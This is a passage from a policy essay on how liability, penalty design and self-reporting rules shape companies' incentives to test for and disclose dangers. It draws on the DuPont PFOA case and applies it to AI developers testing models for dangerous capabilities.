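A later study by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case* (2017), used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. They concluded that polluting was rational for DuPont, given a reasonable estimate of its chances of being caught, even though preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health. They found that the company's control of most of the information was a common reason why liability, regulation and concern for its reputation had all failed to stop it.

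Independent research eventually changed that. In a separate settlement with local residents, DuPont agreed to pay for a panel of three epidemiologists and not to dispute, in those residents' cases, that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it. By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,550 claims for $670.7 million, roughly 40 times the EPA settlement.

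### Why AI developers test anyway

Several developers tested for dangerous capabilities before any law required it, although the example of the knowledge rule predicts that a developer will never test. Developers have commercial reasons to test, since they need to know what a model can do in order to sell it and could lose customers and staff after a surprise break-in. Hacking ability is also close to programming ability, which developers measure constantly. Commercial interest is a weaker motive for testing skills that few customers want, such as helping to make a pathogen.

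The evidence from 2025 is mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in July that only three of the seven companies it assessed had disclosed substantial testing for dangerous capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI released Grok 4 that month without a safety report and published one in August. A company can test without publishing, so these facts are better evidence about disclosure than about testing. Even so, reputation affected some companies more than others.

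Anthropic has also published results that made it look bad. In 2025 it announced that it could not rule out a weapons-related ability in Claude Opus 4, and in 2026 it searched its records for break-ins and disclosed what it found. But no possession offence applied to its models at the time, and developers might be less open if such an announcement could lead to prosecution.

A wilful blindness rule reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, but not for the developer in the cost example, because that developer estimates the probability at only 10%. A recklessness rule would probably apply to that developer, because spending $5 million to avoid an expected loss of tens of millions is an obvious precaution.

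Liability can also affect what people write down. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. An engineer who thinks a lawyer may read every message will be slower to write "this result worries me". A company can have its lawyers direct the tests in the hope of keeping what they find confidential, but then fewer of its staff will learn from the results.

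Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said much the same about nuclear operators. Both views can be correct, because the effect of a record depends on the liability rule. A careful developer benefits from detailed records when it has to prove that it took care. But when the prosecution has to prove knowledge, an alarming message can only hurt the company, and the lack of one does it no harm.

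### Comparing the remedies

A separate duty to test removes most of the advantage of ignorance, but companies may run only the tests on the regulator's list. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had concealed the "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". The duty should therefore include following up on warning signs.

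The penalty for not testing also has to rise with the developer's suspicion. A developer that expects a bad result saves more by avoiding the test, because it would probably have to spend $100 million after testing. The table uses the costs from the example and assumes that regulators catch one offender in four and that no victim can trace the harm. The 62% figure is the warned developer's estimate after its basic test.

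| What the developer does | Expected cost it avoids | Penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the test when it thinks the ability is 10% likely | $15 million | $60 million |
| Cancels the test when it thinks the ability is 62% likely | $67 million | $268 million |
| Finds the ability and does nothing | $100 million | $400 million |

A flat penalty of $80 million would give the first developer enough reason to test, but not the second. Penalties that rise with knowledge are therefore fair and also useful for deterrence. But they must start above zero. If skipping the test carried no penalty and concealment carried one of $400 million, a developer could avoid any penalty by not testing.

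Protection for prompt self-reporting applies to a developer that has tested and found something. Louis Kaplow and Shavell analysed this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If offenders who report themselves pay no more than they could expect to by staying silent, they have a reason to come forward, and the state spends less on finding them. If the fine is $400 million and the chance of being caught is one in four, a developer that reports should pay at most $100 million. A careful developer that has just discovered the ability should pay nothing, because it has done nothing wrong.

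Chemical regulation suggests that limiting penalties can lead companies to disclose a lot of information. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties at $1 million for any company that searched its files for studies it should have reported under section 8(e). Companies sent in more than 10,000 studies, which also shows how poorly the reporting duty had worked for the previous 14 years.

The EPA's general policy on self-audits has sensible limits that an AI law could copy. To escape the punitive part of the penalty, a company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and before the government or an outside party would have found it. The EPA can still take any profit the company made from the violation. Under similar terms, the careful developer would be protected if it promptly reported an ability that its own retesting revealed. The knowing developer would not be protected if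 it reported only after the outsiders had published their results.

Reporting is useful even when the developer has already fixed its own model, because other companies may have similar models with the same ability, and people who downloaded the weights need a warning. The developer itself gets little of this benefit. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) argues similarly that no single company may have enough reason to pay for research into precautions, so a whole industry can fail to adopt a precaution that would be worth its cost. New elicitation methods are an example, because once one developer has published a method, its competitors can use it for free. This is a strong reason for governments to fund such research.

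Outside testers weaken a developer's control over what it learns. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their risks properly. The experts should not depend on the developer for their choice of test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, modelled sellers who choose which tests to run and disclose, and found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A developer could buy a certificate that its model had passed, and customers would learn little about how close it had come to failing. DeMarzo and colleagues also found that a planner could improve matters by raising the certification standard.

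Outside testing has its own risks. Copies of the weights may leak, and the same few experts may test every leading model with similar methods and miss the same abilities in each. A regulator could reduce the risk of leaks by having testers work on the developer's servers, and could assign testers at random from an approved list instead of letting the developer choose. The developer would pay a fee whatever the result, much as DuPont paid for the panel that found the links to disease.
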